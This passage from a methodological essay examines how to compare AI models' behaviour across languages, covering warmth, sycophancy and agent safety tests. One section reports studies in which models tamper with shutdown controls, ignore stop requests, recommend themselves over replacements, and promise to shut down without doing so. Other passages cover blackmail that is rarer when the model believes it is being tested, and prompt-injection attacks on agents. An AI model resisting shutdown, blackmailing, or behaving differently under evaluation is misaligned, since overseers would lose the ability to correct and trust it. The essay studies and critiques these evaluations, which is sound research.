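People use Claude for different things in different languages. Suppose 40% of Hindi conversations and 20% of English ones are about personal problems. Suppose also that, in both languages, Claude is warm in 70% of these conversations and 30% of the others. Claude would then be warm in 46% of Hindi conversations (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%) and 38% of English ones (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%). The 8-point difference would come entirely from what people asked about.

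Anthropic adjusted statistically for this, using each conversation's task and topic and the values the user expressed. In the example, comparing conversations about personal problems only with each other would remove the difference. Adjusting for the user's values matters because Claude may just be responding in kind to a friendly or exacting user.

Some differences between users can remain after these adjustments. For example, two people may ask for the same kind of career advice, one in a single line and the other in three formal paragraphs. The adjustment for users' values could also remove too much. If Claude's warmth early in a conversation makes the user friendlier, holding the user's friendliness constant removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

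The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes captured about 15% of the variation left after these adjustments. If the 339 values were unrelated, any four axes would capture only about 1.2% (4/339), so the groups of values are real patterns in the labels. But the axes leave out about 85% of the remaining variation, so two languages with the same position on all four could still differ in other ways.

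The differences are also small for any one conversation. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth by 0.17 standard deviations and Opus 4.6 toward rigor by 0.10. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 would be warmer than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With about 15,000 conversations per language, even a difference of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would be distinguishable from chance, but a bias in the labels could be just as large.

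### Labels and axes in each language

The labels may be less accurate in some languages, as in other studies that use a judge. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models studied, did the labeling, and that Anthropic checked the labels by hand and by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. Anthropic could not rule out some remaining bias.

A small labeling error could create a false difference between languages. Suppose the labeler marks "encouragement" in 30% of English conversations and 35% of equally encouraging Hindi ones, perhaps because it mistakes a polite Hindi verb form for a kind word. For a label this common, a gap of 5 percentage points is about 0.11 standard deviations, as large as Opus 4.6's entire lean toward rigor.

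The translation check addresses the right problem but may miss this example, because a conversation translated from English keeps much of its English manner, while a real Hindi conversation is full of respectful forms that might mislead the labeler. It would help to also translate real Hindi conversations into English and check whether they are still labeled as warm. If they aren't, someone who speaks both languages would have to decide whether the translation removed a courtesy or the labeler wrongly labeled the original as warm.

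Anthropic derived one set of axes and placed every language on it, but the published article doesn't describe any test of whether the same axes appear within each language. This is a separate problem, which corresponds to configural and metric invariance in factor analysis. In English conversations, a model might be less rigorous when it is warmer, while in Hindi it might be both at once, for example by correcting a mistake after a friendly remark.

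Suppose, as an invented example, that a reply's score is the number of warm values it has minus the number of rigorous ones. A typical Hindi reply has six warm and four rigorous values, so it scores 2, while a typical English reply has three warm and four rigorous values, so it scores −1. Claude is equally rigorous in both languages and only warmer in Hindi, but the scores make it appear to lean toward rigor in English.

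Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can express both ends of an axis in one conversation. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, but that depth could occur with brevity, and candor with execution. Reporting the two ends separately for each language would show whether Claude expresses more warmth, less rigor or both in Hindi. Repeating the whole analysis within each language would show whether the same four axes fit that language. Each language has about 15,000 conversations, which is enough data to try this.

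### Questionnaires and conversations compared

Questionnaires and studies of real conversations have nearly opposite strengths. In a questionnaire, the same questions appear in every language, so researchers can compare answers pair by pair and check whether a different translation changes them. They can do this with any model they have access to. But the score is based on answers to a questionnaire that few users would ever give a chatbot, and on the Political Compass, the format of the test can affect the answers as much as the language does.

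Real conversations show how models behave with actual users, including habits that researchers didn't think to test for. The users' messages aren't translated, so bad translation can't explain the results. But the messages differ from one language to another, so researchers have to adjust for those differences statistically before comparing languages. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private.

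Surveys and studies of real conversations also measure different things under the same name. A survey records how important a model says honesty is. Anthropic's study counts a conversation toward honesty if Claude was frank about something, such as an obvious flaw in the user's plan. A model could rate honesty equally highly in Hindi and Russian but point out the flaw only to the Russian-speaking user.

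Questionnaires and real conversations can be combined. A developer could take a few hundred real requests for feedback, with the users' permission, have bilingual people translate them in both directions, and give each version to the same model several times. Every request would appear in both languages, as in a questionnaire, but the model would be doing what users ask of it. If Claude were still warmer in Hindi when the business plan and the user's tone were the same, differences in what users ask for could not explain it, though problems with the translations or the labels still might.

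## What is known about power-seeking and agent behaviour across languages

Nearly all the evidence on whether models seek power or resist shutdown comes from tests in English. No research paper appears to have given agents the same power-seeking or shutdown test in several languages. One small study compares self-preservation in six languages, using simulated conversations. Larger multilingual studies of agents have instead measured competence, fraud, data leaks and resistance to attacks.

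### How researchers test for power-seeking

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of English test questions, many with yes/no answers, and counted how often other models chose the answer that favored a tendency such as seeking power. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that models' answers expressed a desire for more resources and less oversight. Researchers still use questions about power, sometimes with free-text answers. In *Cortex* (2026), a judge first checks that the answer is meaningful and then rates it on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 means that it rejects power.

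Since models' self-reports predict their behavior poorly, many newer tests give the model tools. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office-like tasks, a model has to finish its analyses before its virtual machine is switched off. It can request an extension, but it could also take a shortcut by tampering with the shutdown controls. Across all seven tasks, two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the 86 shortcuts, and three of the tasks accounted for 85%. The researchers ran every task in eight variants, which changed conditions such as monitoring and permission but not the language.

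Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and tested whether seven models complied. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. In the developer sessions, models failed to comply with 2.7% of direct requests to stop, but only 0.3% of notices that the task had been cancelled.

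In *SurvAIval*, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or give up access to a system. A judge rates the agent's behavior, and a program checks the record of its tool use. Fifteen models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition of self-preservation is broad and includes agents that argue first and then comply. But in 35% of the self-preservation episodes, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, which a test that checked only what the agent said would have missed.

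In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a slightly better one. In each of 1,000 scenarios, each model answered once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. A model showed self-preservation if it recommended itself in both roles. Thirteen models did so in more than 40% of the scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

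The prompts printed in these last three papers are in English, and none of the researchers set out to vary the language.

### Self-preservation in six languages

Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, used Petri to test one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese. They translated the scenario descriptions and the auditor's instructions, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. An index of five behaviors, including self-preservation and deceiving the user, was 34.2% higher (about 2.8 compared with 2.1) in the four languages that the researchers think had less training text.

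Self-preservation varied most. Its average score was 1.0 in English, Chinese and Arabic, 2.6 in Portuguese, 3.4 in Spanish and 4.4 in Vietnamese. These averages are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each came from only five conversations. In that case, one Portuguese conversation scoring 9 and four scoring 1 would produce the 2.6. The averages also leave out scenarios that scored 1 in every language, so they overstate how common the behavior was.

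The statistical test also overstates the evidence for a gap. It gave a probability of 0.019 that so large a gap would arise by chance, but it treated 30 scores (five behaviors in six languages) as independent. If we compare whole languages instead, Chinese and English have the two lowest averages, but there are 15 possible pairs among six languages, so this would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

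Petri's auditor also improvises, so it may have pressed the model harder in Vietnamese than in English, in which case the model was responding to a different conversation. Language instructors checked ten translated samples in Chinese and Spanish, but none in Vietnamese, which had the highest score. The study justifies a larger test, but it is weak evidence that this model protects itself more in some languages.

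### Agent tasks in eleven languages besides English

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated 805 tasks from four English tests into eleven languages. It translated only the instructions and left the tools, files and web pages in English, because people often use English-based software in their own language.

Scores on maths and programming hardly changed, perhaps because those prompts are mostly formulas and code. Scores changed much more on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks, and on the Agent Security Benchmark, in which attackers try to make an agent misuse its tools.

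| Test | English | Average of the other eleven languages | After translating those prompts back into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (correct answers) | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| Agent Security Benchmark (successful attacks) | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% |

Translating the prompts back into English closed about half of each gap. The agents were then reading English, so the remaining gap more likely comes from changes of meaning during translation than from deeper limits in how agents reason across languages, which is Hofman and colleagues' explanation. The half that closed is better evidence that language itself has an effect.

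*MAPS* shows that the language of the instructions can change what an agent does even when its surroundings stay the same, but not that agents seek more power in other languages. An agent that obeys an attacker more often in Hindi may be worse at recognising attacks, and it might also obey shutdown requests more often.

### The safety institutes' exercise

Government AI safety institutes also translated the tools. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data, or the task carried a risk that the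 agent had to notice.

Model A behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14% to 35%. Only Model A showed an advantage in English. Each task ran only once per model and language, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a single language and 11 for a difference between two languages.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent could fail an innocent task either by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of these tasks failed during execution even in English. The two judges also disagreed with the human reviewers, one in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. Seah and colleagues treat the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods, and its lessons about translation are more useful than its ranking of languages.

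### Safety instructions that backfired in Japanese

Fukui (2026) reports in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that safety instructions made groups of agents behave better in English but worse in Japanese. Ten agents with different personas talked for 15 turns in a simulated residential facility, where events became increasingly coercive and sexual. Some or all of the agents received a prompt with instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

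Fukui scored each group with an index that rises with private thoughts and sexual content and falls with protective statements. Giving more agents the safety prompt lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. In a larger experiment with 16 languages, the prompt worked as intended in eight. The improvement in English appeared in all three model families that Fukui tested, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

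The index uses separate lists of sexual and protective keywords for each language, and treats text in parentheses or asterisks as private thoughts. A refusal that names a sexual act could count as sexual content, and an agent that writes "(I have to protect her)" could raise the score for private thoughts. Fukui argues that flaws in the lists don't affect comparisons within a language, because the same list applies with and without the safety prompt. This holds only if the prompt doesn't change how agents phrase things. If it made Japanese agents object more indirectly, the keywords would miss some of their objections.

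The paper is also unclear about what language the safety prompt was in. One passage describes it as English in every condition, and another lists it among the translated materials. If it was in English, the Japanese groups had to apply English instructions to a Japanese conversation. The experiment shows that a safety prompt's effect needs to be checked in each language, but the index measures something quite different from power-seeking.

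### Why agent scenarios are hard to match

A questionnaire item is often a single sentence, but an agent scenario may include a system prompt, user messages, tool descriptions, policies, files and error messages, which must all be consistent with each other. In the institutes' exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up, so the tool failed. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks into Southeast Asian languages, checks for this problem by comparing the product names in orders with those in the catalog. It flags any product with two translations and any two products that share a translation.

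Leaving the tools and files in English avoids such mismatches, but then the agent works in two languages in the Hindi version and one in the English version. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models follow high-priority instructions better when these are in a language they handle well, but are also worse at overriding low-priority instructions written in such a language. If an agent's task is in English and the order to stop is in Hindi, the agent may carry on because the English instructions have a stronger effect. The change of language could also make the order look like an attack. In *ShutdownMod*, suspicion of the request was the most common reason models gave for not stopping on command-line tasks, at 39% of non-compliant responses.

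Poor comprehension can distort sycophancy scores, but in agent tests it can either raise or lower the score. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden shortcut in 10% of runs in both English and Hindi, but succeeds in 80% of those attempts in English and 40% in Hindi. A program that counts only completed shortcuts will give scores of 8% in English and 4% in Hindi, so the model will look more restrained in Hindi.

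A confused agent can also appear to be resisting. In most *SurvAIval* scenarios, the agent has to call a tool to shut itself down or give something up. An agent that ends the conversation too early never makes the call, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent self-preservation comes from limited ability. They also wrote versions in which the shutdown happens automatically unless the agent blocks it. Running both versions in Hindi would help distinguish inability from resistance, because an agent that merely failed to act would seem to resist in the first version and comply in the second.

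The role-reversal test has a similar weakness. A model that answered at random would recommend itself in both roles 25% of the time. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 3.5%, answered at random in a fifth of the Hindi scenarios, its rate would rise to about 8% (0.8 × 3.5% + 0.2 × 25%). The tester could detect random answering by checking whether the model also recommended the other system in both roles more often.

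Politeness can also affect the scoring. In 43% of the cases where Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in *SurvAIval*, it handed the decision back to the human, which counts as delay. In a language where people normally ask a superior to confirm an important step, this could be ordinary courtesy.

### Scenarios that look like tests

Models may behave differently if they recognise a test, and awkward translation or a mixture of languages could make a test easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated.

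Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 6% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of the English scenarios as tests and 60% of the Hindi ones, its overall rate will be 5% in English (0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1%) and 3% in Hindi (0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1%). The difference would come entirely from how realistic the scenarios seemed.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful. In the institutes' exercise, one agent completed a harmful task while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. In *SurvAIval*, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes that earlier studies of evaluation awareness used only English, and compares matched requests in English and five Indic languages. A tester could ask a separate model to guess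 which transcripts are tests, and check whether its guesses are more accurate in some languages than in others.

### How many runs a rare behavior needs

Suppose an agent resists shutdown in 2% of runs in English and 4% in Hindi. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

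runs in each language, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model 168 times. With that many runs per language, we would expect about three cases in English and seven in Hindi, and the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.6 points.

Repeated runs of one scenario, like those of one model, aren't independent. If the tester runs each scenario 20 times and differences between scenarios account for a tenth of the variance, the required number of runs rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 3,300 per language. This takes about 165 scenarios, slightly more than the institutes translated. Using the same scenarios in both languages can reduce the number.

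Another option is to make the behavior more common, for example by blocking the official route to finishing the task. If the rates were then 15% and 30%, about 120 independent runs per language would be enough. But the result would apply only to agents that cannot finish the task without breaking a rule, and the difference between languages might change when the official route is open.

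## Telling a real difference in behaviour from a difference in measurement

Tests for invariance and differential item functioning detect items that stand out from the rest. They will miss a translation fault that moves all the items together in the right proportions, however many models the tester includes.

### A bias that passes every test

In the factor model, the expected answer to item *j* is *τ*_j + *λ*_j*ξ*, where *τ*_j is the intercept, *λ*_j the loading and *ξ* the level of the construct. Suppose the Hindi translation raises each answer in proportion to the item's loading, by *cλ*_j. The expected Hindi answer is then

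(*τ*_j + *cλ*_j) + *λ*_j*ξ*

= *τ*_j + *λ*_j(*ξ* + *c*)

The first line describes a biased translation, and the second describes a perfect translation and a respondent whose level of the construct is *c* units higher. Both predict the same data, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. In the earlier four-item example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, a bias with *c* = 0.5 would raise the items by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.45 points. Scalar invariance would hold, and the tester would report that models are half a unit more sycophantic in Hindi.

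Sočan explains that psychologists normally treat a difference in the construct's average as a finding about the groups and not as a sign of faulty measurement, but the algebra shows that this is an assumption.

A proportional shift is also fairly plausible. If the translator makes every Hindi user sound more insistent, the effect may well be largest on the items where deferential models give way most, which are the items with high loadings. If all the loadings are equal, a shift of the same size on every item will also pass.

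Some comparisons remain valid despite this kind of bias. *Bias and Equivalence*, an overview of cross-cultural testing, describes scores that have the same unit in each population but a different zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Kelvin. A tester could say that one model is half a unit more sycophantic than another in Hindi, but not that either is more sycophantic in Hindi than in English.

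To compare the languages, the tester needs evidence from outside the test. Survey researchers can sometimes get this by checking answers directly. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to a survey method, mentions checking reported voting against public records and self-rated health against medical tests. There is no similar check for how deferential a model is in Hindi, so the tester has to design studies in which a real difference in behaviour and a translation fault would produce different results.

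### Changing one language at a time

A Hindi test usually changes the language of the item, the instructions and the reply all at once. The tester can vary them separately, as in these invented results for the 200-claim test:

| Item | Instructions | Reply | Agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 30% |
| English | Hindi | English | 31% |
| English | English | Hindi | 33% |
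| Hindi | English | English | 41% |
| Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | 45% |

Here, 11 of the 15 points come from the item, 3 from the reply and 1 from the instructions. Running all eight combinations would show whether the effects depend on one another.

They can depend on one another strongly. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, put 68 questions to five models and measured the length of the replies:

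| | Reply in English | Reply in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 428 words | 204 words |
| Prompt in Norwegian | 268 words | 345 words |

Replies averaged 316 words for English prompts and 306 for Norwegian ones, but they were 39% shorter when the prompt and reply languages differed than when they matched. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because the researchers capped the length of replies and some of the Norwegian ones stopped mid-sentence. The same pattern could still distort a sycophancy test, since a shorter reply has less room for a correction. Testers should state the reply language in every condition, so that the instruction doesn't appear only when the languages differ.

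Models that reason before they answer add a fourth language, that of the reasoning. The study plan in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns the language of the visible reasoning separately from those of the task and the answer. Models often mix languages when they reason, so the plan compares runs by assigned language, even when the model didn't keep to it. Dropping those runs could leave an unrepresentative set.

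A related design keeps the language fixed and changes the content. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares ratings of norms in four societies, once with all the prompts in a single language and once with each society's prompts in its own. When all the prompts are in one language, any effect of that language on the use of the rating scale applies to all four societies. Similarly, a tester could present American and Indian users' requests in both English and Hindi. If the model deferred more to the Indian users in both languages, the content of their requests would be a likely cause.

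None of these designs can separate Hindi from a particular Hindi translation. That requires more than one translation.

### How many translations a comparison needs

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source and predicts how much each source would matter in a larger or smaller study. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the method to ratings by language models, using simulated data.

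Suppose a tester gives a sycophancy test to one model in many languages, with several independent translations into each, and finds these variances, in squared percentage points:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Language (true differences between the languages' averages) | 4 |
| Translation (differences between translations into the same language) | 4 |
| Item by language (items that draw more agreement in some languages than others) | 8 |

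Averaging over translations and items reduces the last two. With *T* translations per language and *n* items, the dependability of the language differences is

4 / (4 + 4/*T* + 8/*n*)

This is the share of the variance in the languages' observed averages that comes from the languages themselves.

| Translations per language | Items | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 / 8.2 = 0.49 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 / 6.2 = 0.65 |
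| 2 | 400 | 4 / 6.02 = 0.66 |
| 6 | 40 | 4 / 4.87 = 0.82 |

Adding four translations per language reduces the margin of error much more than writing 360 more items, which barely helps. For a single pair of languages, such as Hindi and Japanese, the variance of the difference is 2 × (4/*T* + 8/*n*), where *T* is the number of translations per language and *n* is the number of items. With 40 items, the margin of error is about 4 points for two translations per language and 2.6 for six.

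The choice of prompt and judge causes the same problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) points out that making a test longer shrinks its margin of error but not the error from those choices, so a margin that ignores them becomes less trustworthy. In an English safety test with 141 items, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which source of error matters most. A tester could run one before paying for six translations.

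A pilot with only a few models or languages can't precisely estimate how much they vary, though. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval of 0.020 to 4.136. A tester with only two languages would have even less information about how much languages vary in general, so they should report the margin for that pair instead of a dependability figure.

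The translations also have to be versions of the same test. Messing requires alternative prompts to keep the same task, content and answer format, so a Hindi version adapted to use a different scenario doesn't count as another translation.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between translations. If all six Hindi translators choose the respectful *aap*, its effect will be counted in the variance for language and will look like a real difference in behaviour. Kishore built a shared bias of this kind into the simulated ratings, so that each standard deviation of length added 0.23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, beyond what human raters gave. The ratings still had high reliability and agreed well with the human ones, and the bias appeared only in a direct check for length. A tester who suspects that politeness is affecting the results should likewise check directly, by asking some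 of the translators to use the familiar *tum*.

Most of the clear differences between languages remained after the political questionnaires were retranslated, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5 switched from scoring 0.3 points further left in Spanish than in French to scoring 1.1 points further right.

### Rating fixed characters

Respondents may also use the answer scale differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), King, Murray and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes to correct for this. They asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The same people then rated fictional characters on the same scale. One, Alison, lacks clean water but supports an opposition candidate who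 is likely to win and has promised to help. Another, Moses, also lacks clean water, but he can't vote and suffers in silence. Each character has the same amount of say no matter who does the rating, so when people rate the same character differently, they are using the scale differently.

In their raw answers, the Mexican respondents reported having less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's own ratings of the characters, the order reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

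With one low and one high character, a simple version of the correction is

adjusted score = (own rating − low character) / (high character − low character)

For example, a model might rate its own readiness to give way at 4 out of 10 in English and 6 in Hindi. It might also rate an assistant who keeps a correct answer at 2 in English and 4 in Hindi, and one who abandons it at the first objection at 8 in English and 10 in Hindi. The adjusted score is (4 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.33 in English and (6 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.33 in Hindi, so the whole difference between the self-ratings comes from how the model uses the scale.

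King and colleagues assume that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters, and that they understand each character the same way in every language. A model could violate the first assumption by holding itself, as an AI, to a different standard from the characters, especially if it speaks as an AI more often in one language. The second assumption is easier to meet if the descriptions stick to concrete behaviour.

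The method corrects only for how the answer scale is used and assumes that the question means the same to everyone. It can't reveal whether the users in a Hindi sycophancy test sound more insistent than those in the English version. The model's self-report also remains just as poor a guide to its behaviour. Vignettes are probably more useful for checking a judge that rates replies from 1 to 5. The matched English and Hindi replies suggested earlier could serve as the vignettes, and the tester could use the judge's ratings of them to adjust the judge's other ratings.

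### Testing the same tendency in another format

A second format helps only if it doesn't share the suspected fault. Putting the same insistent Hindi users into a longer conversation would reproduce the problem. The tester could instead ask the model to grade a quiz form on which the user has already ticked an answer. A tick expresses the user's opinion without a form of address or wording that could sound insistent. The tester would also need to give the model blank forms to check whether it knows the answers in each language.

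If the model accepts wrong ticks 15 points more often in Hindi, even on questions it answers correctly on a blank form, insistent wording can't be the main cause of the gap. If there is no gap, the wording of the original test becomes the more likely explanation. But there might also be no gap because the model reacts less to a tick than to a person, so the tester should check that ticks affect its answers at all.

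Finding the expected difference in two test formats doesn't prove that it is a difference in behaviour. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues respond to the argument that expected relationships with other variables should take priority over invariance tests. They agree that narrow use of those tests can mislead, but add that results that fit a theory may still be biased. Suppose a tester expects more sycophancy in languages with little training text and finds it in both formats. If the same machine translation system translated both and works badly in those languages, poor translation could explain the whole pattern.

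### One tendency or several

A difference that passes these checks can still have more than one interpretation. The model may have a single tendency to defer that is stronger in Hindi, or it may have a separate tendency in each language that we call by the same name.

One reason to treat a model's behaviour in different languages as a single tendency is that dispositions normally depend on conditions. A glass may break more easily when it is cold, but we still say it has one fragility. Language could be another condition, like how insistent the user is. Training results also support this view. When researchers trained small models in English, the models' political opinions shifted by similar amounts in other languages. In another study, training against sycophancy in English reduced it in other languages.

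A change of language doesn't always move related answers together, which is a reason to treat a model's values as several tendencies rather than as a single score that rises or falls with language. In all eight languages surveyed by Labat and colleagues, the most common answer from Llama 3.1 70B rejected giving men priority for jobs. On whether work should come before leisure, its most common answer was to agree in two languages, disagree in three and stay neutral in three. Across models, answers were most stable on gender equality, same-sex parents and the environment, and varied most with language on work and family duties. Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have fixed the answers on the more stable subjects but not on work and family duties.

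The concept may also differ between cultures, and better questions would not remove that difference. *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of happiness, which people in some cultures understand as an individual achievement and people in others as a connection with other people.

The choice depends on which description better predicts how models respond. If deference on facts and flattery about business plans rise and fall together across models in both languages, the tester can reasonably treat them as one tendency with different levels. Otherwise, the tester should report deference and flattery separately.

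Some of the difference may not be a fault, since a model that corrects people less directly in Hindi may be following the conventions of the language. But indirect wording can also hide a correction. To check whether it does, the tester could show the replies to readers who can't judge the claim themselves and ask them whether it is true. If 90% of English readers and 89% of Hindi readers reject the false claim, the model has informed both groups about equally well. If only 60% of the Hindi readers reject it, the indirect style has left many of them misinformed.

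### From results to claims

The table assumes that a model scores higher on a sycophancy test in Hindi than in English, except in the last row.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| One translation and no further checks | The model scored higher on this Hindi test than on this English one |
| The gap disappears when bilingual people score the replies | The judge caused the gap |
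| The gap disappears with other translations, or when the English wording matches the Hindi | The wording caused the gap |
| The items group differently in the two languages | The model's results in each language, without a comparison of overall levels |
| A few items with equivalent wording account for the gap | The model behaves differently in those situations |
| Invariance tests pass, but there is only one translation | Either the model is more sycophantic in Hindi or the translation shifts all the items together |
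| The gap persists across independent translations, but in only one format | Hindi versions of this test generally draw more sycophantic answers |
| The gap also persists in a format without the suspected fault, and the tester has checked knowledge and scoring | The model is more sycophantic in Hindi in situations like those tested |
| Explicit corrections are rarer in Hindi, but readers learn the right answer equally often | The model corrects users less directly in Hindi |
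| There is no gap | Any difference on this test is probably smaller than the margin of error, though biases may have cancelled out a real one |

To let readers judge which row applies, a multilingual report should state:

- the full text of every version, who translated it and how, and which items needed a change of content
- the languages of the items, instructions and replies, and the form of address
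- how many independent translations there were, and how much the scores differed between them
- the exact model version, dates, settings and number of runs (Levy Yeyati and colleagues recorded the version for every call, since a model can change while its public name stays the same)
- what counted as a respondent, and which sources of error the margins include
- the judge's error rates in each language, and who provided the human labels
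- how often the model refused, gave an unusable answer or replied in the wrong language, and how the scoring treated those replies
- the results of any invariance or item tests, with scores both with and without the flagged items
- direct checks for biases that all the versions might share, such as politeness and length
- separate results for each language as well as the differences between them
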